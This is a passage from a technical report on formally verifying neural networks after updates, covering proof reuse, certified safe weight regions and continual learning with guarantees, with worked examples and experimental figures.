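| 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |

So designing for verification works, but it greatly reduces accuracy and doesn't remove the computing problem. Across six such networks, 3,000 of 60,000 attempts (to the nearest hundred) were still unfinished after 1,000 seconds each. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* similarly criticizes training that limits how sharply a transformer's output can change with its input. Such limits interfere with the selective attention that makes transformers capable, and the resulting guarantees cover only very small changes.

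A more modest proposal is to have AI write conventional software with proofs, and to rely on that software instead of the AI. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes the software but doubts that it can replace capable AI systems, because learned models outperform hand-written programs at many tasks. Restricting AI to being a tool is also unstable, because a user can turn the tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying out each answer automatically.

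Dickson expected AI to improve formal verification too late to matter, while Omohundro expected it to make proofs quick and easy to produce. So far, Omohundro has been closer to right about how hard proofs are to find. AI systems now write computer-checked proofs of research-level theorems, and they can also build verifiers. A two-person team used the coding agent Claude Code for two months to build Vibecheck, which came second in VNN-COMP 2026. It solved 3,108 instances, 56 fewer than the winner, and gave no wrong answers.

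Proofs that are easy to produce are especially useful because a proof checker can confirm them even when their author is not trusted. But some true properties may have no short proof for even a highly capable system to find. AI can also draft a formal definition of harm, but a proof checker cannot determine whether that definition matches what people mean by "harm". If the definition leaves out help that a user collects in small pieces over many conversations, a correct proof will not cover that kind of help.

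## Reusing a proof after the model has changed

A verifier that starts from nothing after every update repeats much of its earlier work. Suppose an update to the small example network makes the first hidden unit count for slightly more:

y = 1.1·ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x),

with x still between 0 and 1. The property is still y ≤ 1.7, but the old certificate no longer proves it. Starting afresh with simple ranges, a verifier would first get a limit of 1.1 + 1 = 2.1 for the whole input range. This is too high, so it would split the range at 0.5 and calculate a limit for each half, which makes three calculations in all.

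A verifier that has kept the old split can start with the two halves, so it needs only two calculations. For x up to 0.5, y is at most 1.1 × 0.5 + 1 = 1.55. For x from 0.5 to 1, y is at most 1.1 + 0.5 = 1.6.

The verifier here keeps the division into cases and recalculates the bounds. The two halves of a split cover every permitted input whatever the weights are, so an unsuitable split can waste time but can't lead to a false proof.

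A larger update needs more work. With a multiplier of 1.2, the limit for the upper half is exactly 1.7. With 1.3 it is 1.8, so the verifier has to split that half again and needs four calculations, compared with five if it starts from scratch. The property stays true up to a multiplier of 1.7, because the largest output is then 1.7, at x = 1. Above that multiplier the property is false, and the most useful result is a quick counterexample.

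### Keeping the ranges inside the network

Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, keep the ranges that the old proof established for each layer, which they call state abstractions. After an update, the verifier checks each layer separately to confirm that any input within the stored range before it still produces an output within the stored range after it. If every layer passes and the last one still satisfies the property, the old proof holds for the new weights. Each check involves only one layer, so the checks can run in parallel. In the example network, the update changes only the output weights, so the ranges of the hidden units are still correct and the verifier only has to redo the final sum.

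Stored ranges are usually wider than necessary, and reuse depends on this slack. In one of Cheng and Yan's examples, a simple range calculation gives a unit an upper limit of 12. A slightly larger set of inputs raises this limit to 12.4, which would prevent reuse of the proof, but an exact calculation shows that the unit's value never exceeds 6.2.

If the values leaving a layer really don't fit inside its stored range, the verifier widens that range and recalculates the following layers until the values fit inside an old range again. The old proof applies from that layer onwards. In the worst case, the first layer fails, the values never fit again, and the verifier has to redo the whole proof.

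Cheng and Yan also propose reusing a network abstraction, which is a simpler network whose possible outputs include all those of the original. If the old proof was about the simpler network, and that network's possible outputs also include all those of the updated model, the proof applies to the updated model too.

The last method uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the output can change as the input changes. Suppose the constant is 100 and every newly permitted input lies within 0.02 of an old one. Each new output can then differ from an old one by at most 2. If the old outputs lay between 1 and 8, the new ones lie between −1 and 10, which is acceptable if the property allows anything from −10 to 10. This helps when the set of inputs grows but the weights stay the same. Updating the weights would require a new constant.

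The experiment used a one-tenth-scale model car that follows a lane using a camera. Cheng and Yan verified only the layers after the convolutional layers, which process the image, largely because the tools of the time could not handle the whole network. They recorded the range of every value entering the verified part and added a margin. While the car drove, a monitor noted any image that produced values outside these ranges. This triggered a new proof that used the widened ranges as its input set.

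The paper's fastest new proof took 0.16% of the original time, but it covered a wider input set with the weights unchanged. For four fine-tuned versions of the network, the new proofs took 4.19%, 4.68%, 8.52% and 37.52% of the original time, making them about 3 to 24 times faster. These figures somewhat understate the computation needed, because they count only the slowest of the pieces that ran in parallel. The method also assumes gentle fine-tuning, with a learning rate (the size of each training step) of about 0.001.

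### Keeping the tree of cases

Branch-and-bound produces a tree with the original problem at the root and the solved cases at the leaves. Ugare and colleagues' tool, IVAN, stores this tree and uses it to verify the updated network. In their four-ReLU example, five of the nine bound calculations were for the final cases, and the other four failed and led to further splits. After a small update, IVAN can go directly to the five final cases.

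Skipping the earlier attempts alone saves less than half of the calculations if a fresh search would have built the same tree, because a tree with n final cases has only n − 1 earlier attempts. A verifier that always starts from the old tree can add splits but never remove any, so over a long series of updates the tree would gradually fill up with splits that no longer help.

IVAN therefore prunes the tree. It scores each split by how much the bound improved in the branch that improved less, and removes the splits that achieved little. If it has to split further, it favours ReLUs with good scores. In the example, the first split had achieved little. Removing it leaves three final cases, and IVAN proves the property for the updated network in three calculations instead of nine.

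In the main tests, the researchers compressed the weights of image classifiers to 16 or 8 bits. Then, as a stress test, they randomly changed every weight by 2%, 5% or 10%. The table gives IVAN's speed relative to the same verifier starting from scratch, so a figure below 1 means reuse made verification slower.

| Network | Hidden units | 16-bit | 8-bit | 2% change | 5% change | 10% change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
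| Digits, fully connected | 512 | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Digits, convolutional | 9,508 | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Photographs, convolutional | 4,852 | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| Photographs, wider | 6,244 | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| Photographs, deeper | 6,756 | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

The average speed-up was 2.4-fold on the compressed classifiers and 3.8-fold on compressed versions of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks. (Both are geometric means, which limit the influence of extreme cases.) The savings were concentrated on the hard proofs. In the case with the largest speed-up, 43-fold, pruning cut the tree from 345 nodes to 28 and the time from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. For the same compressed network, 83 other properties gained less than 1.2-fold or became slightly slower to verify, but this hardly matters because they were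 easy and took IVAN about 16 seconds altogether.

With a 10% change, reuse slowed verification on four of the five networks, because the old splits no longer suited the new weights and the verifier had to work through them before making better ones. Ugare and colleagues argue that changing every weight by even 2% alters a network more than compression or fine-tuning usually does. That is reasonable for compression, but I am less confident about a long run of retraining on users' reactions. An operator who isn't sure could start an incremental search and a fresh one at the same time and stop when either finishes, but would need enough compute to run both.

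For changes to the last layer alone, Ugare and colleagues prove how large an update the old tree can tolerate. The tree remains sufficient if the size of the change is at most

margin / (‖C‖ · η).

The margin is how far the old bounds beat the property's threshold. C is a vector listing how much each output counts in the property, and ‖C‖ is its length. η is the greatest length that the vector of values entering the last layer can have within the verifier's ranges. The size of the change is the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes.

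In the original example network, both halves had a limit of 1.5, so the margin is 0.2. The property concerns a single output, so ‖C‖ is 1. The hidden values are at most 0.5 and 1 in one half and at most 1 and 0.5 in the other, so η is √1.25, or about 1.118. The old split is therefore guaranteed to work if the output weights change by up to 0.179 in any direction. The update from 1 to 1.1 is within this range. A proof that only just succeeded would have a margin near zero and tolerate almost no change. Safe regions extend this idea by working out in advance which weights an update may reach.

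IVAN helps less when an update has broken the property, because the old tree comes from a search that found no violation. *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a tool called Olive, which first checks the cases most likely to contain a counterexample. Olive clearly outperformed IVAN when a counterexample existed and did about as well when the property held. This improvement is worthwhile for a release gate, where a fast rejection is as useful as a fast approval.

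### Keeping the reasons why a violation is impossible

IVAN's tree refers to particular ReLUs, so it can be reused only on a network with the same structure. Network pruning, which deletes some connections or units to save memory, can change that structure. (It is unrelated to pruning a search tree.) *MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) stores information that depends less on the order of the splits.

In each final case of a proof, the verifier assumes that certain ReLUs are on and others off, and shows that no violation is possible under those assumptions. Often only a few of the assumptions matter. In Li and Li's example, the verifier rules out a violation in a case that fixes three units. It then finds that it can drop the third assumption, and eventually that it needs only the assumption that the first unit is off. When no more assumptions can be dropped, the remaining set is called a minimal unsat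 core ("unsat" is short for "unsatisfiable"). Short cores are useful because they exclude many cases at once. A core with one assumption excludes half of all combinations of on and off, while a core with three excludes an eighth.

After an update, MUC-G4 tests each stored core on the new weights. If the core still rules out a violation, the verifier can skip every case that contains it. If not, the verifier searches that part of the problem again.

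Li and Li tested this on compressed versions of all 45 aircraft networks, with two properties. In 17.4% of the cases every old core was still valid, and in the rest at least 90% of the cores were. Verification was 14.1 times faster on average. They also deleted 20% of the connections in eight small digit classifiers with 20 to 200 hidden units. Verification there was 9.2 times faster on average, but the old cores remained valid much less reliably. In about one case in six, at most 20% of them were still valid, probably because the pruning had removed some crucial connections. Three of the 32 problems took much longer with the old cores than without them.

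Comparing these speed-ups with IVAN's would be misleading, even though they look better, because Li and Li measured theirs against a plain solver of their own. They chose it so that the search strategies of existing verifiers would not affect the results, and they acknowledge that its overall performance may be unsatisfactory. The best verifier in the 2026 competition needs only about two seconds to solve many of the aircraft problems from scratch. An operator could easily do better with a fresh run of a fast verifier than with an incremental run of a slow one. Li and Li suggest combining their cores with a stronger verifier, which seems the right way to find out how much the cores help.

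### Many questions about one network

Reuse also works when the network stays the same and the question changes. For example, an engineer may want to know the largest change to an image that never alters a classifier's answer. The usual method is to try one size, then a larger or smaller one, running a new verification each time.

Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, reuse conflicts from earlier verification queries in later ones. A conflict is a combination of ReLU states that the verifier has shown cannot occur together with a violation for any input in a given set. The same is true of any smaller set inside it, so the verifier can reuse the conflict without checking it again, provided that the new query concerns the same network and is at least as narrow as the old one.

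The first example network, with x from −1 to 2, shows why the network has to stay the same. Its two hidden units can't both be off, and this remains true for any range of x within this one. But if an update changes the first unit to ReLU(x − 1.2), both units are off whenever x is between 1 and 1.2. A verifier that relied on the old conflict would skip these inputs and could miss a violation. MUC-G4 avoids this error by testing its cores on the new weights.

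In a search for the largest harmless change to each of 1,000 handwritten digits, reusing learned conflicts cut the average time from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, making the search 1.35 times faster. The number of digits solved within the time limit rose from 160 to 185. The largest speed-up, 1.92 times, came on 491 questions about a safety certificate for a spacecraft docking system, which the verifier answered by repeatedly dividing the input range. In a third test, the verifier looked for small sets of pixels sufficient to determine how a network classified a traffic sign. Reuse barely changed the average size of these sets, which was 844 pixels compared with 849 without it.

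After an update, an operator who needs to prove several related properties could start the first proof from the old tree, then reuse the conflicts from that proof in the others. The two gains would not necessarily multiply, because both methods may skip some of the same cases.

### Proof templates and their limits

A proof template is a set of ranges at some layer inside the network, together with a proof that any values within those ranges lead to an acceptable output. To answer a new question, the verifier can calculate ranges up to that layer and, if they fit inside the template, skip the remaining layers.

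In the original example network, suppose the template limits h₁ and h₂ to values between 0 and 0.8. Their sum is then at most 1.6, which satisfies y ≤ 1.7. Inputs from 0.3 to 0.6 give ranges of 0.3 to 0.6 for h₁ and 0.4 to 0.7 for h₂, which fit within the template. For inputs from 0 to 0.1, h₂ can reach 1, which is outside the template, so the verifier has to continue to the output.

A template sometimes still works after an update. With the multiplier of 1.1, this template gives a limit of 1.1 × 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.68, which is still low enough, so after a single check it can be used for every later question about the new network. With a multiplier of 1.2, the limit would be 1.76, which is too high for the template to be useful. *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) transferred templates to compressed and pruned versions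 of a network and verified them up to 4.1 times faster than DeepZ, an established verifier, did without templates.

*Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, August 2026) examines when templates help. It concerns many questions about one image and one network, not successive updates. A typical problem is to prove that no change to any three pixels can alter the network's answer. A digit image with 784 pixels has about 80 million possible sets of three. Verifiers reduce this number by letting larger groups of pixels vary at once, since a proof for a group covers every set of three within it. Even so, tens of thousands of questions can remain for each image.

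The study gives a formula for the speed-up, S. If the network has L layers, the template is at layer k, and a fraction ρ of the questions fit it, then

S = 1 / (1 + c − ρ(L − k)/L).

The last term is the work saved, and c is the extra work as a fraction of ordinary verification time:

c = λm/r + ηm/(Lν).

Here m is the number of templates and r is the number of questions. Making one template takes λ times as long as an ordinary verification, comparing a question with one template takes time η, and calculating one layer takes time ν, which the formula assumes is the same for every layer. As the number of questions grows, the time spent making templates falls per question, but the time spent on comparisons recurs with every question.

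If every question fits and the extra work is zero, the formula reduces to S = L/k. Better templates cannot raise the speed-up above this limit, because the verifier still has to calculate the first k layers. For a network with nine layers, the limit is 4.5 at layer 2, 3 at layer 3 and 1.125 at layer 8. More realistically, if half of the questions fit a template at layer 3 and the extra work is 10%, the speed-up is 1.3. If none fit, S is 0.91, so verification takes 10% longer than it would without templates.

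Matching a template at an early layer can therefore save the most work, but Das and colleagues found that questions generally match templates better at later layers. This is because the network has by then reduced many slightly different images to similar internal values.

The main obstacle is undecided ReLUs (the paper calls them unstable neurons), whose inputs can be positive or negative. When a question fits inside a template, the template's ranges are at least as wide as the question's, so every ReLU that is undecided in the question is also undecided in the template. A template that covers many questions therefore contains every ReLU that is undecided in any of them.

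Suppose a layer has 200 units, and each of 20 questions leaves ten of them undecided. The template needs only ten undecided units if they are the same ten for every question, but it needs all 200 if no two questions share any. In that case the verifier has to approximate every unit in the layer, the errors build up through the later layers, and the template will probably be too loose to prove anything. Using many narrow templates would avoid this problem, but making and comparing them would take more computation.

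To measure this, Das and colleagues calculated the share of units that are decided in at least a given percentage of the questions. When this share was low, few questions fitted the template. A high share did not guarantee a good fit, because two questions can agree on which units are on and still have ranges in different places. In the early layers of two networks trained on photographs, most units were decided in most questions, yet the templates rarely matched.

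The training method made a large difference. Networks trained to have provable guarantees usually matched more often than ordinary ones, so template reuse tends to work best on models whose developers planned for verification.

The paper's tool, FastCert, first tests 200 sample questions for each image. It estimates how many would fit at each layer with one, two or four templates, then uses templates only where the formula predicts a gain. On one digit classifier trained for provable guarantees, 98.6% of the questions fitted, and verification was 2.10 times faster than without templates. On an ordinary photograph classifier, none fitted, and an earlier method that always puts one template at each of two fixed layers slowed verification by about a tenth. FastCert predicted that templates would not help there and slowed verification by only about 1%.

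Across 48 combinations of network, dataset and verification method, FastCert was on average 1.13 times faster than the earlier template method. Compared with verification without any reuse, FastCert ranged from slightly slower to 2.10 times faster, while the earlier method could be up to 14% slower. These gains are modest after several years of work on templates, and the formula leaves limited room for larger ones.

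### What reuse saves an operator

For a small update, reuse can make a new proof two to four times faster, and occasionally much faster than that. IVAN's average speed-up of 2.4 times would cut a 12-hour proof to five hours, just short enough for Composer's release cycle, but a 24-hour proof would still take ten. These are only illustrations, because none of these methods has been shown to work on a model anywhere near Composer's size. The largest network in the experiments on updates had fewer than 10,000 hidden units.

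After a large update, the operator may save nothing or even lose time. If the new model has a different structure, as when Together AI switched from a Mistral model to a Ministral one, there is no matching tree to reuse.

Every variant still needs its own check. If a company hosts 1,000 fine-tuned copies of a model, a proof for the base model may shorten each verification, but the company has to run all 1,000 and repeat them whenever the copies change.

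## Limiting updates to a region proved safe in advance

An operator can also prove the property in advance for a whole set of possible weights, called a safe region, and then keep every update inside that set. These updates need no new proof, whatever data or training method produced them.

In the small example network, let the two output weights be a and b:

y = a·ReLU(x) + b·ReLU(1 − x),

with x from 0 to 1. Both weights start at 1, and an update may move each of them by up to r. The original proof, which split the inputs at 0.5, gave a limit of 1.5. Neither weight can now exceed 1 + r, so the same split gives

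y ≤ 1.5(1 + r).

This stays within the limit of 1.7 if r is at most about 0.133. One calculation therefore covers every pair of weights between 0.867 and 1.133. It applies to fine-tuning, compression and tampering, because the proof depends only on the final weights.

The certified region is much smaller than it could be. The output is always a weighted average of a and b, so it can't exceed the larger of the two, and the property actually holds for r up to 0.7. The calculation certifies only 19% of that distance, or about 3.6% of the safe square with two weights. With 100 weights and the same ratio for each, it would certify about 10⁻⁷² of the safe volume.

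The verifier can certify a larger region by doing more computation. If it splits the inputs into ten pieces instead of two, the bound becomes 1.1(1 + r) and the certified r rises to about 0.545. The extra computation may be worthwhile because the operator does it once per region, not once per update.

### Searching for a large region

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues define a safe region for models in general. They use a function φ(θ, x, y) to score how badly a model with weights θ does on an input x whose correct answer is y. In their experiments, the score is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A connected set of weights T that contains the current weights is a safe region if

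E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ for every θ′ in T,

where E is the average over a stated distribution of inputs and δ is the highest acceptable error. If δ is 0.05, every model in the region must be right at least 95% of the time on average.

A set that contains only the current weights meets this definition whenever the current model is good enough, but it allows no updates. The researchers therefore look for the largest region they can. Searching through every possible shape is intractable, so their experiments use boxes, which give each weight a lower and an upper limit. Bound propagation then gives a range for each output, using no more than four times the computation of running the model normally. An example counts as correct only if the right class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest possible score.

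The search adjusts the limits by small steps and tries to maximise

size of T + λ·(δ − worst-case error in T),

where λ is a penalty that is never negative. Two steps alternate:

1. Move the limits in the direction that increases the whole expression.
2. Raise λ if the worst-case error is above δ, and lower it if the error is below δ.

If the box grows too large, λ rises until the error matters more than the size, and the box shrinks again. Accuracy changes in jumps, so it can't guide small steps, and the search instead uses the probability that the model assigns to the right answer. Because of this substitution, and because the search may stop slightly outside the constraint, a final calculation with the true accuracy determines which certificate the box gets.

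In one run, the box was still growing after 1,000 steps, but smaller boxes from early in the search left the most room for learning the next task. Later steps widened the limits on weights that hardly affected the output, while the weights needed for the next task stayed almost fixed. The method therefore saves several boxes during the search, certifies each one, and chooses between them during the update.

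### Bringing an update back inside

Projection replaces the proposed weights with the nearest point in the region. For a box, it moves each out-of-range weight to its nearest limit. Suppose the proposed weights for the example network are a = 1.3 and b = 0.95. Projection changes a to 1.133 and leaves b unchanged. The proposed weights were safe because neither exceeds 1.7, so projection discarded part of a harmless update.

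Projecting after every training step makes more sense than projecting once at the end, because the weights that weren't clipped can then adapt to the limits. Clipping a finished model may disrupt weights that work only in combination.

A model that has learned several tasks has to stay in the region for each of them. With boxes, the overlap is easy to calculate. Suppose the first task's box allows a weight to range from 0.8 to 1.2, and training on the second task moves the weight to 1.15. If the second task's box allows 1.1 to 1.5, the overlap is 1.1 to 1.2. The overlap always contains the current value, but it can only stay the same or shrink as tasks accumulate. An operator who has kept some old examples can avoid this shrinkage by computing a new box around the current weights that satisfies all the requirements together.

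### Certified and achieved accuracy

*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier method, InterContiNet, which starts with a large box of weights and shrinks it until the guaranteed accuracy reaches a chosen share of the actual accuracy. The model must then stay inside that box while it trains on the next task, which gets a smaller box within it.

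On small pictures of clothing, the network reached 95.3% accuracy on its first task. With the share set at 95%, the method guaranteed first-task accuracy of about 90.5% for the rest of training. With the share set at 5%, the guarantee was below 5%, but first-task accuracy stayed above 90%. A certificate can therefore greatly understate the model's actual accuracy.

The researchers also split MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 into five pairs of classes each and trained a network on one pair after another. The table compares its average accuracy after all five pairs with that of a network trained on all ten classes at once.

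| What the network has to do | MNIST, in boxes | MNIST, all at once | CIFAR-10, in boxes | CIFAR-10, all at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose within a pair it is told | 98.9% | 99.7% | 72.6% | 93.1% |
| Give one of two labels, without knowing the pair | 77.8% | 99.0% | 69.5% | 90.5% |
| Tell all ten classes apart | 40.7% | 98.5% | 19.1% | 82.7% |

The boxes cause only part of the gap, because learning in sequence is hard for every method. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a common method that penalises changes to important weights, scored only 18.9% on the ten-digit test. But a method that trains the new model to imitate the old one's outputs scored 49.4% on that test, better than the boxes, and 93.0% on the easiest CIFAR-10 test, though it gives no guarantee.

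Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues repeated the digit experiment with a network of two convolutional layers and one final layer, keeping all three layers inside the box. They show most of their certified and achieved accuracies only in charts. In the ten-digit test, their average accuracy was competitive with that of methods that offer no guarantee, and their boxes kept more flexibility than InterContiNet's, which tended to collapse.

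The exact figures for learning a second pair of digits are less encouraging. A box computed without information about that pair allowed only 20% accuracy on it. When the search had some examples of the new digits in advance, it could freeze the 82.5% of weights that mattered least for them and leave more room for the others. Accuracy then rose to 73%, with a standard deviation of 15 to 18 points between runs. Without such examples, the best variant reached 39%. Planning the region around the next update helps, but a company can do this only if it knows roughly what the update will be.

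Training with this method on two digit tasks took 43.2 seconds, including 12.9 seconds to search for the region. Ordinary training took 16.1 seconds, and InterContiNet took 70.1.

For CIFAR-10, the researchers trained all of ResNet18, a standard image network, on the first task. They then changed only its final classifier, and the box covered only that part. When the task was to tell animals from vehicles, their method was consistently more accurate than the alternatives, but its certified minimum accuracy was lower than the accuracy those alternatives achieved.

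The text experiments have the same restriction. In each, an existing language model turns a text into a list of numbers, and a single trainable layer classifies the list. The researchers trained this layer to recognise hate speech in one collection of online comments, certified a box for it, and updated it on five other collections. Some updates lost a little accuracy on the new data, while others matched or beat a model trained with EWC. The certificates often guaranteed that the classifier would keep a substantial part of its original accuracy. A sentiment classifier trained on English and updated for other languages gave similar results.

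These experiments show that a region can be useful for a classifier attached to a language model, but the language model itself never changed, so they don't show that a chatbot's refusals would survive fine-tuning. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues write that their method can accommodate arbitrarily large models, but so far this is true mainly because the language model can stay frozen.

### What the guarantee covers

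The proof for the example network covers every input from 0 to 1. The certificates for these classifiers are weaker, because they limit only the average error on a stated distribution. Suppose 2% of the prompts in a refusal test concern biological weapons and a region guarantees correct behaviour on 97% of all prompts. A model inside the region could still give harmful answers to every weapons prompt. The operator could certify a second region for those prompts and keep the model inside both, but this would allow fewer updates.

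An average can hide even more if it measures a loss instead of counting failures, as Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) prove with a simple construction in *Beyond Average Safety*. Suppose the operator allows the average loss on safety prompts to rise by 0.1. If the loss rises by 2 on 5% of the prompts and stays the same on the rest, the average rises by exactly 0.1, and the model passes.

Entesari and Fazlyab instead limit the share of safety prompts on which the loss rises by more than a set amount. Their method corrects each training step just enough to respect this limit. They tested it on language models with 4 to 9 billion weights, using adapters and training data with a large share of harmful examples, and it outperformed the existing defences they compared it with. But the theoretical guarantee requires exact values, while training estimates them from small batches, so an update can still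 leave the safe set. Checking whether it has left also requires running the safety prompts through the model, whereas with a certified box the operator only compares each weight with its two limits.

A certificate about a distribution also needs a margin for sampling error, because testers see only some of the possible inputs. Hoeffding's inequality gives this margin for N independent examples as

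√(ln(1/β) / (2N)),

where β is the accepted probability that the guarantee is wrong. With 10,000 fresh examples and 99% confidence, the margin is about 1.5 percentage points. To promise 95% accuracy, the region therefore needs a certified accuracy of about 96.5% on the sample. With 1,000 examples the margin is 4.8 points, and reducing it to 0.1 points would take about 2.3 million.

The operator has to fix the region before drawing these examples, because Hoeffding's inequality applies to a score whose definition doesn't depend on the sample. If the search uses the same examples, it widens the box wherever those examples allow, and the certified accuracy comes out too high. In the extreme case, a search with a single example could return an enormous box that guarantees the right answer on that example but few others.

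Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues ask for data held out during training, but this margin is valid only if the search for the region doesn't use that data either. InterContiNet computes its guarantees on the training examples, so they don't automatically extend to new ones. An operator can compare several finished boxes on one fresh sample by dividing β among them. For 20 boxes, this raises the margin from 1.5 points to about 1.95.

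The certificate counts an example as correct only if every set of weights in the box gets it right. This score depends on the box and the example, not on the update, so one sample covers every update that stays in the box, even one that an attacker designs after seeing the sample.

The guaranteed accuracy can be lower than the true minimum because the certificate assumes the worst weights for each example separately. Suppose a weight may lie between −1 and 1, and the model gets one example wrong if the weight is below −0.5 and another wrong if it is above 0.5. No single weight makes it get both wrong, so its accuracy on the two examples is always at least 50%. But the certificate counts both as failures and guarantees only 0%.

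### A stronger guarantee for small reinforcement-learning problems

If engineers can list every dangerous situation, a region can guarantee safe behaviour in each of them. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, do this for agents that move around small grids. Their method has three stages:

1. A rule marks every action that could lead directly to an unsafe state, such as stepping towards an adjacent hole. A program then lists all states in which at least one action is unsafe.
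2. The search finds a box of weights within which the network's preferred action is safe in every listed state.
3. The agent learns its new task by ordinary reinforcement learning, with projection after every step.

The network gives each action a probability, and the agent takes the most probable one. If a state has m safe actions with a total probability above m/(m + 1), the agent will take a safe one, because at least one safe action has a probability above 1/(m + 1) and all the unsafe actions together have less than that. With two safe actions, the threshold is two thirds. Below the threshold, the agent may take an unsafe action, as it does when the safe actions have probabilities of 0.38 and 0.23 and an unsafe one has 0.39.

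In the game Frozen Lake, the agent has to reach a goal without falling into holes. The researchers trained it on one layout, adapted it to another and tested it on both, with these average results:

| Grid and method | Safe choices in listed states, old layout | Episodes without a fall, old layout | Success on new layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4, ordinary training | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| 4×4, EWC | 94% | 60% | 100% |
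| 4×4, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 8×8, ordinary training | 49% | 0% | 100% |
| 8×8, EWC | 79% | 12% | 100% |
| 8×8, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 88% |

No sampling margin is needed because the certificate covers every listed state. In Frozen Lake, the input also identifies the current layout, which makes the two behaviours easier to keep separate. A second game, in which the agent collects apples and avoids poisoned ones, has no such label. All of SafeAdapt's choices in the listed states of the old task were again safe, compared with 93% for the other two methods, and it earned as much reward on the new task as ordinary training did.

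The guarantee applies only to the old task, so the agent can still fall into a hole that exists only in the new layout. The agent may also be safe without being useful, because the box may not contain any weights that let it reach the goal. The 88% success rate on the larger grid suggests that the limits were starting to hinder the agent. As Anisimov and colleagues acknowledge, the method needs a finite list of states and actions, so it doesn't yet suit a robot that relies on camera images.

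### Keeping individual certificates through retraining

In *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, Pham and Sun (2024) let retraining change the weights as long as the proof can be kept or restored, which is more flexible than fixing a box of weights in advance. Each certificate stores a range for every unit in the network.

The method first generates a few examples from the inputs that each certificate covers and adds them to the new training data. It also penalizes changes that push the units outside their stored ranges. After each round of training, a verifier rechecks the certificates. If a proof fails, the program loosens ranges where the property allows it and adjusts individual units until the proof succeeds.

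The researchers trained a network to recognise the digits 0 and 1 and certified that its answers for 25 images would stay the same if the pixels changed slightly. They then retrained it four times, adding two new digits each time. All 25 certificates still held, but final accuracy over the ten digits was only 34.2%. With ordinary retraining, none of the certificates held and final accuracy was 19.5%.

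The final network recognised 64.4% of the zeros, 78.1% of the ones and more than 95% of the recently learned eights and nines. Its accuracy on the digits 2 to 7 was 0%, because no certificate or stored example protected them. Preserved certificates therefore don't show that the whole model is still sound.

Keeping 20% of the old training data raised the final accuracy to 89.5%, again with all 25 certificates intact. Ordinary retraining with the same old data reached 90.1% and ended with all 25 certificates, though it had temporarily lost some. The trade-off was sharper on CIFAR-10. With old data, Pham and Sun's method kept all 25 certificates and reached 33.8% accuracy, while ordinary retraining reached 45.8% but kept only eight certificates.

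The generated examples preserved all 25 digit certificates without the penalty or the repair step. In a separate test on 42 aircraft collision-avoidance networks, only one needed repair. An operator may therefore do well to try generated examples, and check the result with the verifier, before imposing hard limits on the weights.

### Why regions run out of room

Small changes to many layers can combine into a large change in the output. Suppose a network multiplies an input of 1 by ten weights in a row, all initially 1, and its output must not exceed 1.7. If each weight may rise by r, the output can reach (1 + r)¹⁰, so r can be at most about 0.054. With 100 weights, r can be at most about 0.0053.

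Bound propagation leaves even less room for updates, because its bounds get looser with every layer. *BARRIER* (2026), a paper on removing information from trained models, calls this loosening the wrapping effect.

Limiting updates in this way restricts early layers the most. *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) derives a bound that multiplies a change in one layer by a factor for each layer after it. If every factor is 2, a change nine layers before the output adds 512 times as much to the bound as the same change at the output. For this reason, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that the early layers of a deep network may become effectively frozen. An update could then still recombine the features those layers detect, but could hardly make them detect new ones.

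Long sequences of updates make the problem worse. InterContiNet could still learn at the end of a sequence of 20 image tasks, but Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge that a very long sequence or a very deep network could reduce the region to nothing.

Even an exact region might not contain the weights that a new task needs. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews evidence that safety-trained language models occupy a "safe basin" of weights, and that fine-tuning moves them away from it when the best weights for the new task lie elsewhere. Projection would keep the model in the basin but make it worse at the new task. No training method can avoid this trade-off if safety and the new task require different weights.

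*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that it is unreliable to identify the directions in which weight changes damage safety and allow any training that starts out in other directions, because that training can later curve towards the damaging ones. A box avoids this problem because projection keeps the weights inside it after every step. But none of these experiments produced a useful box for all the weights of a language model.

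The guarantee can also stop applying when the inputs change, even if the weights stay inside the region. Suppose every model in a region answers at least 99% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones correctly. If 10% of questions are hard, overall accuracy is at least 95.1%. If that share rises to half, the guaranteed minimum falls to 79.5%. Checking the weights would not detect this, so the operator also has to monitor which questions users ask.

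## The cost of verifying very many model variants

Popular open models now have hundreds or thousands of variants each, and an operator who verifies them one at a time needs a full proof for each. A safe region covers every update that stays inside it, so one proof can serve many variants.

### How many variants there are

In late October 2026, the *Models* page of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, listed 3,192,960 models. Many are modified copies of a few popular ones. *hf derivatives monthly*, a dataset on the same site, counts 134,553 variants of models from Qwen, Alibaba's model family. They include 94,320 adapters, 28,908 fine-tuned copies and 9,564 compressed copies. The variants come from 271 base models, which have an average of about 350 adapters and 107 fine-tuned copies each. Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, has 17 base models in the dataset,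 with an average of about 2,280 variants each, nearly all adapters.

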